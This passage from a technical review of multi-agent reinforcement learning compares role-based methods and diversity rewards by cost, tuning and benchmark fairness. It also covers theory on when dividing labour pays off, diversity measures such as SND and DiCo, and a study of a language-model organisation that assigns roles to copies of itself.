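| Separate networks | $4m$ | $30m$ | $100m$ | $1{,}024m$ |
| Linear hypernetwork | $5m$ | $31m$ | $101m$ | $1{,}025m$ |
| Hypernetwork with 64 hidden units | $65m$ | $65m$ | $65m$ | $65m$ |

The table leaves out smaller terms, such as the agents' embeddings and the input weights for their IDs. For scale, a single layer from 64 to 64 units has 4,160 parameters, and the hypernetwork needs 270,400 parameters to generate it.

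Tessera and colleagues counted parameters for teams of 4 to 1,024 agents and found that HyperMARL's larger version has many parameters even with a small team, but adds few as agents join. With 64 hidden units, it has fewer parameters than separate networks only above 65 agents, and none of their learning experiments had more than 30. With 16 hidden units, which some of their SMAX settings used, the threshold falls to 17 agents. They name the parameter count as HyperMARL's main limitation and suggest generating the weights in chunks to reduce it.

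A method with more parameters in total does not necessarily have a larger policy. In the Dispersion test with equal numbers of learned parameters, HyperMARL generated policies ten times smaller than the shared networks they outperformed. The enlarged QMIX in the ROMA paper isolates the effect of model size less cleanly, because its two added layers, of 80 and 25 units, also make the network deeper and create a 25-unit bottleneck.

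Tessera and colleagues measured how quickly each design computes actions and how much graphics memory it uses as the team grows. They ran the tests on one T4 graphics card with recurrent policies and batches of 128, averaging 100 passes through the network in each of ten trials. They describe HyperMARL as a balance between shared and separate networks, and say separate networks would do worse in real deployments because moving and synchronising many sets of weights also takes time.

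This test covers only choosing actions, not learning from them. The paper lists training times, such as 8 to 24 hours per run for the simulated robots, but it gives a range for each group of tasks rather than a time for each method. There is also no timing of ROMA or EOI on the same hardware, so these results don't show which of the two takes longer to train.

### What remains after training

Much of each method is needed only during training. The table shows which parts can be removed before the agents are deployed.

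| Method | Only during training | Also when the agents act |
|---|---|---|
| ROMA | Mixing network, trajectory encoder, dissimilarity network | Role encoder, role decoder, value network |
| EOI with QMIX | Mixing network, classifier, intrinsic value functions | Value network |
| CDS | Mixing network, networks that predict observations | Shared and private value functions |
| R3DM | Mixing network, clustering, contrastive loss, two world models | History encoder, role encoder, value network |

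EOI adds nothing to the agents after training, so they run at the same speed as ordinary QMIX agents. ROMA must run its encoder and decoder at every step because the role depends on the latest observation. In Firefighters, the decoder needs about 4,700 multiplications per step. This is roughly a fifth of the 24,600 or so that the recurrent layer needs if its input, like its hidden state, is 64 units wide. On MMM2, which has 18 actions, the decoder needs more than half as many multiplications as the recurrent layer. These networks are small, so the extra computation would matter mainly on very limited hardware.

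HyperMARL can avoid the repeated work because the policy weights it generates depend only on the agent's identity. A designer can generate each policy once, store it and discard the hypernetwork, but the stored policies then take as much memory as separate networks.

During training, recomputing EOI's bonuses for every batch takes only a pass through the classifier. An exact update would take much more computation because it would have to account for how a change in the policies changes the classifier and, in turn, the bonuses. The term for this effect contains the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column per classifier parameter. With 10,000 parameters, the matrix would have 100 million entries. Jiang and Lu leave the term out, as researchers commonly do in similar problems, and alternate between updating the classifier and updating the policies.

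R3DM probably takes the most computation to train of the four. It learns two world models alongside the agents, each with its own recurrent network. For the action part of its reward, it also computes what every agent would do in every teammate's role. With ten agents, that means 100 evaluations of the value network per time step instead of ten. Goel and colleagues limited the models to one step of prediction partly to keep training time down. They compare methods by environment steps, so their learning curves don't reflect this extra computation.

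### The runs that learning curves leave out

R3DM's settings show how much tuning it required. Goel and colleagues adjusted three weights in its reward, using nine different combinations across 12 maps, and set a fourth to zero to simplify the search. They also varied the number of role groups, the batch size and the amount of random exploration between some maps.

If a method halves the number of steps per run but finding the right settings means trying nine combinations, the search uses four and a half times as much experience as one run of the slower method. A published curve shows only the run with the chosen settings. Goel and colleagues do not say how many combinations they tried, so the total experience they used is unknown.

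ROMA seems to need less tuning, since Wang and colleagues kept its two loss weights fixed on every map. EOI needed a smaller bonus weight in the 20-agent battle (0.02) than in the grid worlds (0.05), along with a schedule for phasing out the bonus. CDS's best weight varied tenfold across StarCraft maps.

Methods without extra losses or bonuses still need tuning. On the 20-agent SMAX map, Tessera and colleagues tried 24 combinations of embedding size, hypernetwork size and learning rate. Win rates ranged from 8% to 45%, and only one combination beat the shared network's best result of 42%. The shared network's win rate also varied widely with the learning rate, from 11% to 42%, but finding its best setting took three trials.

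On the simulated robots, Tessera and colleagues searched over the clipping value that limits each PPO update. In all four tasks, they chose a value 25% below the default for the competing methods. Generated policies may need smaller updates because one change to the hypernetwork alters many weights at once, though the paper doesn't test this.

### Every paper's own method wins

Other papers have compared the same methods on other tasks. All of these comparisons measure how much agents learn from a given amount of experience or how well they play at the end of it.

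| Tests by | Tasks | Ahead | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Lu | Firefighters | EOI | ROMA |
| Li and colleagues | Pac-Men, football, StarCraft | CDS | EOI |
| Hu and colleagues | StarCraft | ACORM | EOI, CDS, RODE |
| Goel and colleagues | SMACv2 | R3DM | CDS, and ACORM on some maps |

In every row, the method the paper introduced performs best. Combined, the rows give a ranking in order of publication, from ROMA (2020) at the bottom to R3DM (2025) at the top. Real progress could explain this pattern, but so could researchers tuning their own methods more carefully than older ones.

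The ranking also doesn't consistently favour either approach, which suggests that neither is generally faster. A diversity reward beats roles in the first row, roles without a diversity reward beat two diversity rewards in the third row, and the latest winner uses both.

The individual comparisons have weaknesses like those of Firefighters. Li and colleagues found EOI slower than CDS in Pac-Men, but their version of the task differs from Jiang and Lu's, in which EOI did well. Episodes last 100 steps instead of 30, and dots reappear once all the rooms are empty. The team earns a reward as soon as it eats a dot and loses 0.1 whenever no agent eats, whereas Jiang and Lu's team receives its reward only at the end of the episode. The corridors are 4 to 12 cells long, and three of the four rooms are out of sight from the centre.

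EOI's networks probably differed as well. Li and colleagues gave the baselines agent IDs and describe EOI as lacking exclusive value networks, so they apparently ran it with one shared network. EOI used separate networks in its own grid worlds. For the same reason, Firefighters may have favoured EOI against ROMA, and this version of Pac-Men may have disadvantaged it against CDS.

On SMACv2, Goel and colleagues found that CDS earned less reward than R3DM on every map, and they name ACORM as the best of the older methods. They argue that CDS fragments the team by making all trajectories distinct. That is plausible, but they list reward weights for each map only for R3DM, and CDS is known to need different weights on different maps. R3DM's lead over CDS is also weak evidence for roles over rewards because R3DM contains nearly the same reward, so ACORM's lead over CDS is more relevant.

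Tessera and colleagues were more careful, testing each competing method with its original code and settings on tasks its designers had already tuned it for. But their grounds for leaving out ROMA are not neutral, because the study they cite against it introduced SEAC, another competing method.

### How far StarCraft can settle the question

Most of the evidence on learning speed comes from SMAC, where results depend heavily on how well researchers tune the baseline. Wang and colleagues compared ROMA with QMIX using the QMIX creators' code, with settings already tuned for SMAC, and ROMA still did better on MMM2. A year later, in the study of implementation tricks in QMIX, QMIX reached a 100% win rate on the same map with more thorough tuning and without roles or a diversity reward.

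Tuned QMIX already reaches a 100% win rate on this map, so a role method cannot improve on its final win rate. A role method might still reach 100% in fewer steps, but only a test that tunes both methods equally would show this. Comparing the published curves is not enough, since Goel and colleagues warn that results from different versions of SMAC are not comparable.

SMAC has a second flaw that particularly affects roles and identities. On the original maps, the same units start in nearly the same places in every battle, so policies that see only the time step and an agent ID can win. Each agent can learn a fixed script, such as "walk left for five steps, then shoot", without reacting to the enemy.

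Fixed starting positions also make it hard to tell roles from agent IDs. If the third Marine always starts in the upper left, its starting position identifies it. A role encoder that sorts agents by starting position, as ROMA's did on the ten-Marine map, may have learned little more than an ID. High win rates on such a map don't show that the roles would adapt if the team started elsewhere.

SMACv2 removes this shortcut by randomising teams and starting positions, so agents must infer their roles from their observations. This makes it a better test of whether a division of labour adapts, but it also puts rewards tied to an agent's identity at a disadvantage. The third agent may control a Stalker in one battle and a Zealot in the next. A reward for behaving recognisably like the third agent then encourages habits that suit only one of those units, whereas a role based on the agent's observations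 can change with the unit. CDS's poor results on SMACv2 may be due as much to this mismatch as to the use of a reward.

HyperMARL also ties each agent's weights to a fixed identity, yet it performed about as well as shared networks on two SMACv2-style SMAX maps, where agents could use their observations to adjust to their units. Fixed identities therefore do not always hurt performance on random teams, at least when agents receive no bonus for using them.

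When ten agents faced eleven enemies in SMACv2, every method that Goel and colleagues tested won so few battles that differences in learning speed were hard to see. By contrast, Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) report in *Two-Bridge* that the original SMAC is close to saturation, with many algorithms winning nearly every battle on most maps.

Panda and colleagues also point out that two teams can have the same win rate even if one concentrates its fire and the other lures enemies away, so the win rate doesn't show whether any agent specialised. In their StarCraft benchmark, five Marines start at random locations and can win either by reaching a beacon or by defeating the enemy. The benchmark records how the team won, or whether it lost by defeat or by running out of time, but not what each Marine did. Their experiments use standard algorithms such as QMIX and MAPPO, without any role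 method or diversity reward.

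## When a team gains from dividing its labour

Role methods and diversity rewards are both based on the assumption that the task rewards agents for behaving differently from one another. Some tasks don't. CDS performed about as well as its baselines on two StarCraft maps that may call for uniform play, and HyperMARL only matched shared networks on SMAX. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, ask which reward functions let a mixed team beat the best uniform one.

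### Efforts within tasks, scores across tasks

In their model, $N$ agents spread their effort over $M$ tasks. Agent $i$ puts a share $r_{ij}$ of its effort into task $j$, and its shares add up to at most 1. An inner operator $T_j$ combines all the agents' efforts on task $j$ into a score, and an outer operator $U$ combines the scores into the team reward:

$$R=U\big(T_1(r_{11},\dots,r_{N1}),\;\dots,\;T_M(r_{1M},\dots,r_{NM})\big).$$

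Both operators ignore the order of their inputs, and neither falls when an input rises. The heterogeneity gain is

$$\Delta R=R_{\text{het}}-R_{\text{hom}},$$

where $R_{\text{hom}}$ is the best reward when every agent splits its effort in the same way and $R_{\text{het}}$ is the best reward when each agent chooses its own split. The gain can't be negative, because a team that is free to differ can also choose to be uniform.

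Whether a team gains from dividing its labour depends on the curvature of the operator that combines the agents' efforts on a task into a score. For a fixed total effort, a Schur-convex operator gives a higher score the more unequally the agents contribute, and a Schur-concave operator does the reverse. An operator of the form $\sum_i g(r_{ij})$ is Schur-convex if $g$ is convex and Schur-concave if $g$ is concave. A plain sum is both, since it depends only on the total.

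With at least two agents, at least two tasks and effort that agents can divide freely, Amir and colleagues prove the following:

- If every inner operator is strictly Schur-convex and the team reward strictly increases with every task score, then $\Delta R>0$, unless every best uniform plan sends the whole team to a single task.
- If every inner operator is Schur-concave, then $\Delta R=0$ for any outer operator.

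Both proofs redistribute effort among agents while keeping the total on each task fixed. The proof of the positive result starts with the best uniform plan and concentrates each task's effort in as few agents as possible, which raises the scores. The proof of the negative result starts with any mixed plan and spreads each task's effort evenly, which never lowers the scores.

### Two drones, with numbers

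Suppose two drones fight two fires, and a drone that divides its time between them wastes much of it flying back and forth. Each drone adds the square of its effort at a fire to that fire's score, so spending half its time there adds only a quarter as much as spending all of it. The team reward is the sum of the square roots of the two scores, so a second unit of progress on one fire counts for less than a first unit on the other.

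| Plan | Score, left fire | Score, right fire | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both drones split their time equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| Both drones stay at the left fire | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |
| One drone at each fire | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Every uniform plan earns 1.41 here, so specialists gain 0.59.

Now suppose the drones lose nothing by moving between fires, so each fire's score is the sum of the drones' efforts there. If both drones split their time equally, each fire scores 1 and the team's reward is 2. Keeping one drone at each fire gives the same scores and reward, so the team gains nothing from specialising, even though it still benefits from covering both fires.

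The positive result has an exception, which applies when the squares are kept but the two scores are added together. One drone at each fire then earns 1 + 1 = 2, but two drones at the left fire also earn 2. Covering both fires is better only if the outer operator favours balanced scores.

Amir and colleagues also prove that a strictly Schur-convex outer operator, which favours unequal scores, removes the gain if the task scores always have the same total. With three or more tasks, only inner operators proportional to a plain sum meet this condition, and the result for Schur-concave operators already rules out a gain for those inner operators.

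### When agents can't split their effort

A real drone can't be at two fires at once, so its effort at any moment is all or nothing. Amir and colleagues therefore calculated the gains both for all-or-nothing effort and for effort that can be split between tasks, using the minimum, mean and maximum as operators. The table shows these gains for two agents and two tasks.

| Outer operator | Inner operator | Gain, divisible effort | Gain, one task per agent |
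|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Maximum | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean | Maximum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | Mean | 0 | 0.5 |
| The other six pairs | | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, one agent is enough for each task, and the team earns only as much as its worst-covered task. The third row shows a limit of the curvature test. The mean gives specialists no advantage when agents can split their effort between tasks, but if each agent must pick one task, the agents in a uniform team all pick the same one and the other gets no effort.

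These gains are calculated from the best possible plans, which learning agents may not find. Amir and colleagues tested whether agents achieve the gains by training teams with separate networks and teams with one shared network in a one-step game, with nine runs each. For two agents with divisible effort, the learned gains were 0.504 and 0.496 where the theory predicts 0.5, and within 0.003 of zero elsewhere. With four agents and four tasks, they were 0.69 and 0.72, slightly below the predicted 0.75.

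Separate networks can also do worse in practice. In a game with eight agents and eight tasks that gave a reward only if all the agents chose the same task, separate networks averaged 0.75 less than the shared network. Amir and colleagues attribute the gap to slower learning and report that longer training removes it.

The pattern held when agents had to move. In a task where two agents approach two goals, separate networks gained 0.21 with the minimum as the outer operator and the maximum as the inner one, 0.12 when the mean replaced the minimum, and nothing with the other pairs. In a football drill, one agent had to score while the other blocked an opponent. The two operator pairs that favour specialists gave gains of 1.76 and 1.18, while two control pairs gave 0.01 and −0.08. The theory doesn't strictly cover the drill, because the operators formed only part of its reward.

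Even when the gain is positive, a shared network may be enough. When Amir and colleagues gave the agents in the two-goal task a sensor to detect each other, the advantage of separate networks shrank as the sensor's range grew. The task still rewarded different behaviour, but agents with a shared network could then behave differently because their observations differed. Each could see where its teammate was and go to the other goal.

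### Searching for tasks that reward specialists

HetGPS, short for Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search, looks for such rewards automatically. It repeats four steps:

1. A team with separate networks and a team with a shared network act in the same simulated environment.
2. The algorithm subtracts the shared team's return from the other team's return.
3. It traces this difference back through the simulator and adjusts the environment's parameters to increase it.
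4. Both teams continue training in the changed environment.

Amir and colleagues used HetGPS to adjust one setting in each of the two-goal task's operators, inner and outer. Each operator was a weighted average that moves towards the minimum when its setting is very negative, equals the mean at zero, and moves towards the maximum when the setting is very positive. Both settings started at zero, and over 13 runs of 90 million steps, HetGPS raised the inner one and lowered the outer one, as the theory predicts. It did the same with a second family of operators, which started as plain sums. It also recovered from a deliberately bad start in three further runs, where the inner setting rose from −5 to about 23 and the outer one fell from 5 to about −17.

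This is good evidence that the theory applies to agents that have to learn and move, but weaker evidence that HetGPS can discover unfamiliar kinds of task, because the researchers had already limited its search to the curvature of the two operators.

### Bottlenecks

The curvature theory covers only the reward, and Amir and colleagues leave open how the environment's dynamics affect the gain. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, approach the question from that side. They adapt Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing, to estimate how much faster a second agent makes the work if both agents do every part of the job:

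$$S=\frac{1}{\sum_i f_i/s_i}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of the work in subtask $i$. For two agents, $s_i$ is 2 if both can do the subtask at once and 1 if only one can. Suppose half the work in a kitchen needs a pot. With two pots, $S=2$, so each cook may as well make whole soups alone. With one pot, $S=1/(0.5+0.25)\approx1.33$, and the cooks have more reason to divide the steps.

In Overcooked, pairs of agents specialised more when the predicted speed-up was low. The correlation was moderate, but the predictions became highly accurate once the researchers controlled for the size of the state space. In larger state spaces, agents tended to specialise even where generalists would in theory have been more efficient, so a learned division of labour does not prove that the task rewards one.

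### Measuring how differently agents behave

To relate diversity to performance, one needs a number for it. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, propose a measure of the same name, SND. It asks how differently two agents would act on the same observation, then averages over all pairs of agents and over a set of observations $O$ collected while the team acts:

$$\mathrm{SND}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)\,|O|}\sum_{i<j}\sum_{o\in O}W_2\big(\pi_i(o),\pi_j(o)\big).$$

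$W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Bettini and colleagues prefer it to the KL divergence because policies often become nearly deterministic. If two normal distributions have means 1 apart, the KL divergence between them is 0.5 when both have a standard deviation of 1, but 50 when both have a standard deviation of 0.1. The Wasserstein distance is 1 in both cases.

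SND falls when agents duplicate one another. If four agents are all at distance 1 from each other, SND is 1. If three are identical and the fourth is at distance 1 from them, only three of the six pairs differ, so SND is 0.5. When all agents are equally distant from each other, adding another at the same distance doesn't change SND, so it can be compared across teams of different sizes.

However, SND doesn't measure the division of labour itself. Marines that share a network can still divide the work according to where they stand, but their SND is zero because each would do the same in another's place.

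### Setting diversity to a chosen level

DiCo builds a team with a chosen SND. Each agent's policy is the sum of a part that all agents share, $\pi_h$, and the agent's own deviation, $\pi_{h,i}$:

$$\pi_i(o)=\pi_h(o)+\frac{\mathrm{SND}_{\text{des}}}{\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}}\,\pi_{h,i}(o).$$

$\mathrm{SND}_{\text{des}}$ is the desired diversity, and $\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}$ is the current diversity of the deviations. If the deviations have a diversity of 0.4 and the target is 0.2, DiCo halves the deviations. This also halves the distance between any two agents, because the part they share cancels in the comparison. The pseudocode in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* starts the estimate $\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}$ at the target and then updates it as a running average over batches of observations.

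The task reward still determines how the agents differ. DiCo determines only by how much.

### Football with a chosen amount of diversity

In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok used DiCo to vary behavioural diversity in simulated football. The learning team faced scripted opponents that became stronger during training. It received a reward for scoring, a penalty for conceding and a small bonus for moving the ball forward. A score of 1 means the team scored in every match, and −1 means its opponents did. Each setting had three training runs.

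With two players a side and no kicking action, teams did best at an SND of 0.2 and worse at 0.1 and 0.5. When players could also kick, which widens the range of possible actions, the best target was an SND of 0.75. Uniform teams often had both players chasing the ball, while diverse teams learned to pass. Teams whose players had separate, unconstrained policies did better than uniform teams, but their players became too different and the teams didn't reach the best scores.

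In five-a-side football without kicking, teams with controlled diversity scored about 1 on average, compared with 0.75 for uniform teams. When players could kick, unconstrained teams failed to learn the task at all. In some diverse teams, one player stayed in its own goal and intercepted attacks, although all five had the same body and nobody had assigned a goalkeeper.

The researchers then played their best diverse five-player team against their best uniform one 10,000 times. The diverse team won 50.6% of the matches and had more possession. The uniform team may have won less than the remaining 49.4%, because matches could end without a goal. Both teams had scored close to 1 against the scripted opponents, so uniform teams could also learn to beat those opponents, at least in some runs.

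In another version, the players had different sizes and speeds. When the starting formation changed, diverse players kept the roles that suited their size and speed. Uniform players had relied on their starting positions to work out their roles, so after the change they all played the same way. The same could happen to shared networks trained on the original SMAC maps, where starting positions are nearly fixed.

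### Rare rewards and repeated disruptions

The exploration experiment used the version of Pac-Men in which teams with too little diversity missed some of the food. Four agents start at a crossing whose corridors have relative lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 2, and the team earns a reward only when an agent eats food at the end of a corridor. DiCo enforced a minimum SND but no maximum. Over six runs, teams with a minimum of 2 or more improved fastest from the start. The difficulty in this task was finding the distant food, as the reward did not prevent agents from dividing the work.

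The last experiment, Dynamic Passage, tested whether teams recover from a change in the task. Two agents of different sizes, joined by a link, have to pass through two gaps in a wall. The researchers compared a shared network with separate, unconstrained ones over six runs, and changed the gaps during training:

| Training iterations | Gaps | Shared network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
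| 0–100 | Both wide | Solves the task | Solves the task, with low SND |
| 100–700 | One too narrow for the larger agent | Reward stays near 0.5 | Reward drops to 0.5, then recovers as SND rises |
| 700–900 | Both wide | Solves the task | Solves the task, and SND stays high |
| From 900 | One narrow again | Drops again | No loss |

Between iterations 700 and 900, both teams earned the same reward, and only SND showed that the separate networks had kept a skill the task didn't currently require. However, the agents differed physically, which was an obvious reason for them to behave differently. The comparison also didn't include a shared network with agent IDs, which could in principle learn to send the larger agent through the larger gap.

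### Predicting whether to share a network

An earlier attempt to match training methods to tasks came from Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL* (a different group from the one that developed ACORM). They measure three kinds of role diversity and give a rule for each:

- Action-based diversity compares how often two agents choose each action over a stretch of time. If it is high, agents should have separate networks.
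- Trajectory-based diversity depends on how much the areas that two agents can see overlap. If less than about 30% overlaps, communication isn't needed.
- Contribution-based diversity compares the agents' estimated values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Above 0.5, a learned mixing network like QMIX's does worse than simply adding the values, as VDN does.

The first rule reflects a trade-off in their error bound. Sharing a network among $n$ agents pools their experience, which reduces the error from limited data by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{n}$, but it also adds a bias that grows with the differences between the agents' best value functions. With four agents, sharing would roughly halve the error from limited data, so it is worthwhile only if the agents' jobs are similar enough to keep the added bias smaller than that reduction.

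Hu and colleagues tested this with VDN and eight random seeds. For five tasks with moving particles, the table shows how much reward each version gained after the learning curves separated.

| Task | Action-based diversity | Separate | Partly shared | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSpread | 14.1 | 142.9 | 176.4 | 198.0 |
| DoubleSpread-2 | 17.6 | 53.2 | 34.6 | 15.9 |
| Tag | 17.8 | 57.3 | 60.9 | 59.2 |
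| Adversary | 18.3 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| DoubleSpread-4 | 19.5 | 192.4 | 91.3 | 5.3 |

The first and last rows fit the rule well, but the middle ones don't. Separate networks helped far more in DoubleSpread-2 than in Tag or Adversary, which have slightly higher diversity. The measure is therefore only a rough guide. It also can't be computed until a team has been trained with separate networks, so it can't be used to predict whether they will help.

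Unit types can't replace the measure for judging whether a team gains from dividing its labour. On a StarCraft map with four identical Marines, separate networks still gained more than a shared one (12.7 compared with 8.4).

### A collective reward and a shared language model

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) studied the division of labour in a much larger system, training a language model with 120 billion parameters to run small organisations. One copy of the model acts as chief executive. It hires up to eight more copies, with the same weights, as specialists and writes a job title and description for each. The agents then work in parallel, exchange messages and share files. Training lasted 200 steps and used 147 environments, including software projects, research questions and business simulations.

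The whole organisation receives one reward, and training reinforces or discourages everything its agents wrote by the same amount. The system has no role encoder and no diversity reward. Roles exist only in the agents' prompts and in what each agent has read and done since. Two features encourage the model to use a team, but neither directly rewards specialists for having different jobs. A penalty applies when the chief executive hires fewer specialists than its budget allows, and a time limit makes parallel work valuable.

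The jobs that the chief executive created changed during training. The table gives the change in each kind of job's share of hires, in percentage points, for the training environments and held-out benchmarks.

| Domain | Training environments | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Building −25.8, verification +13.5, lead roles +11.5 | Building −7.7, verification +5.1, lead roles +4.8 |
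| Science | Research −14.3 | Research −17.7, writing +9.3, verification +9.0 |
| Deep research | Research −10.9, verification +6.4 | Research −11.5, verification +7.4, writing +5.5 |
| Business | Risk +5.8, building −4.2, execution −2.3 | Strategy and planning +7.2 |

Most of the pattern carried over, though less strongly in software. In business, the held-out benchmarks shifted towards a different kind of job.

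The agents differed in behaviour as well as in title, which is stronger evidence of specialisation than titles alone. Lead engineers made twice as many calls to production tools as other specialists, and 6.5% of their calls were for coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. The share of software project plans that split the program into components for different agents to build fell from 71% early in training to 36% by the end, while the share in which one agent builds and others test and review rose from 22% to 49%.

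It is less clear that this division of labour made the organisations better. With eight specialists, the trained model beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by 3.6 points on average across all 16. But the organisation generated far more text, and when Zarov and colleagues made a single agent produce as much, it recovered about four fifths of the gain on the benchmarks where the organisation had been ahead. When eight agents worked independently and a copy of the model picked one of their answers, the result came within a point of the organisation on average. The organisation's clearest advantage was speed, since it produced the same amount of output in about a third of the single agent's time.

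The results behind the averages vary by benchmark in a way that fits the idea of bottlenecks. On JobBench, a set of professional tasks, the organisation scored 37.0%, against 25.2% for the independent agents and 21.4% for one agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark, it scored 41.6%, against 48.3% for one agent. Dividing the work seems to help when the parts can be done in parallel and someone has to combine them.

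Even the JobBench result doesn't isolate the effect of roles, because the organisation's agents could also exchange information and review each other's work. Zarov and colleagues did not compare the organisation with a single agent trained with the same amount of computation, and they acknowledge that they don't know how much each organisational practice contributed. They also point out that the role of chief executive was built in and that the model may have learned about jobs from human text. Giving all eight specialists the same job description, while holding the messages and the amount of output fixed, would show how much the different roles contribute.
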